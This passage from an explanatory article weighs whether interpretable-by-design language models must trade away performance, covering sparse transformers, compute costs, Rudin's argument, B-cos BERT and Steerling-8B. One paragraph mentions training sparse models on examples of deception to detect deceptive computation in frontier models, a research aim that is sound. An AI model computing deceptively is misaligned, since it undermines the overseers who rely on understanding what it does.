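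Even this would take a lot of compute at the current penalty. OpenAI estimated that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 · 10²³ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in about a day. A 100-fold penalty would extend it to about three months, and a 1,000-fold penalty to about two and a half years. The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how the penalty changes with model size.

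The proposal also depends on sparse and dense models computing in similar ways. As preliminary evidence, Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models that differ only in their random initialization. This is weak support, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict, so two models can do poorly on the same tokens even if they compute differently.

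The other proposal is to train bridged sparse models only on narrow kinds of text, such as examples of deception. This saves computing power by explaining less of a frontier model. But a deceptive computation might also occur in texts outside the chosen set, where the sparse model would not explain it.

### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that developers must give up accuracy to get a model people can understand. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data is organised into meaningful categories. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret.

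Her argument draws on the Rashomon property: if enough different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. A developer who never looks for a simple model will wrongly conclude that only a complicated one works.

The experiments on weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, seem to show a tradeoff between interpretability and performance, since at a fixed model size, models with smaller circuits made worse predictions. B-cos BERT also lost accuracy at high exponents.

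These results come from particular methods and don't establish a limit for every readable model. A better method could improve both performance and interpretability. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening their models, but the wider models needed more computing power, so a trade-off remained. A small increase in the exponent also improved both in B-cos BERT, though the conventional model remained more accurate.

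Rudin's examples do not settle the question for general language models either. In the arrest example, the inputs already mean something to people, and chance limits how well anyone can predict the outcome. Once a simple model reaches that limit, a more complicated one cannot predict any better. A language model has to build its own concepts from tokens, and it needs an enormous number of concepts to predict text about law, chemistry and football.

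Language models also keep improving with more computing power long after a small classifier would have stopped. On a task where accuracy soon levels off, a design that needs ten times the compute may be more expensive without being less accurate, but it makes a general model trained on a fixed budget less capable.

A general model's average score can also hide losses on particular tasks. The converted CLIP nearly matched the original on ImageNet but was much worse at identifying car models. A converted language model could likewise match the original on common text but lose rarer skills, and tests on film reviews or news topics would not detect the loss.

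### By-design models with billions of parameters

A few groups have tried interpretable designs at larger scale. The largest softmax linear unit model, with 50 billion parameters, maintained its performance but showed no clear increase in interpretable neurons. A design can therefore preserve performance at billions of parameters but lose its interpretability benefit.

In 2026, the US start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. According to the company, the model's predictions pass through concepts that people can understand, and users can trace each token it generates to the input, to those concepts and to the training data. The company also says the model performs comparably to models trained on several times as much data.

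These are the company's own claims. Comparing its model with other developers' models cannot isolate the effect of the design, because those models also differ in training text and methods. The clearest test would be to train a conventional model of the same size on the same text with the same computing power. Independent researchers would also need to check whether changing a concept alters the output as its label suggests, because a model's predictions can pass through named concepts and still depend on those concepts in ways the names do not convey.
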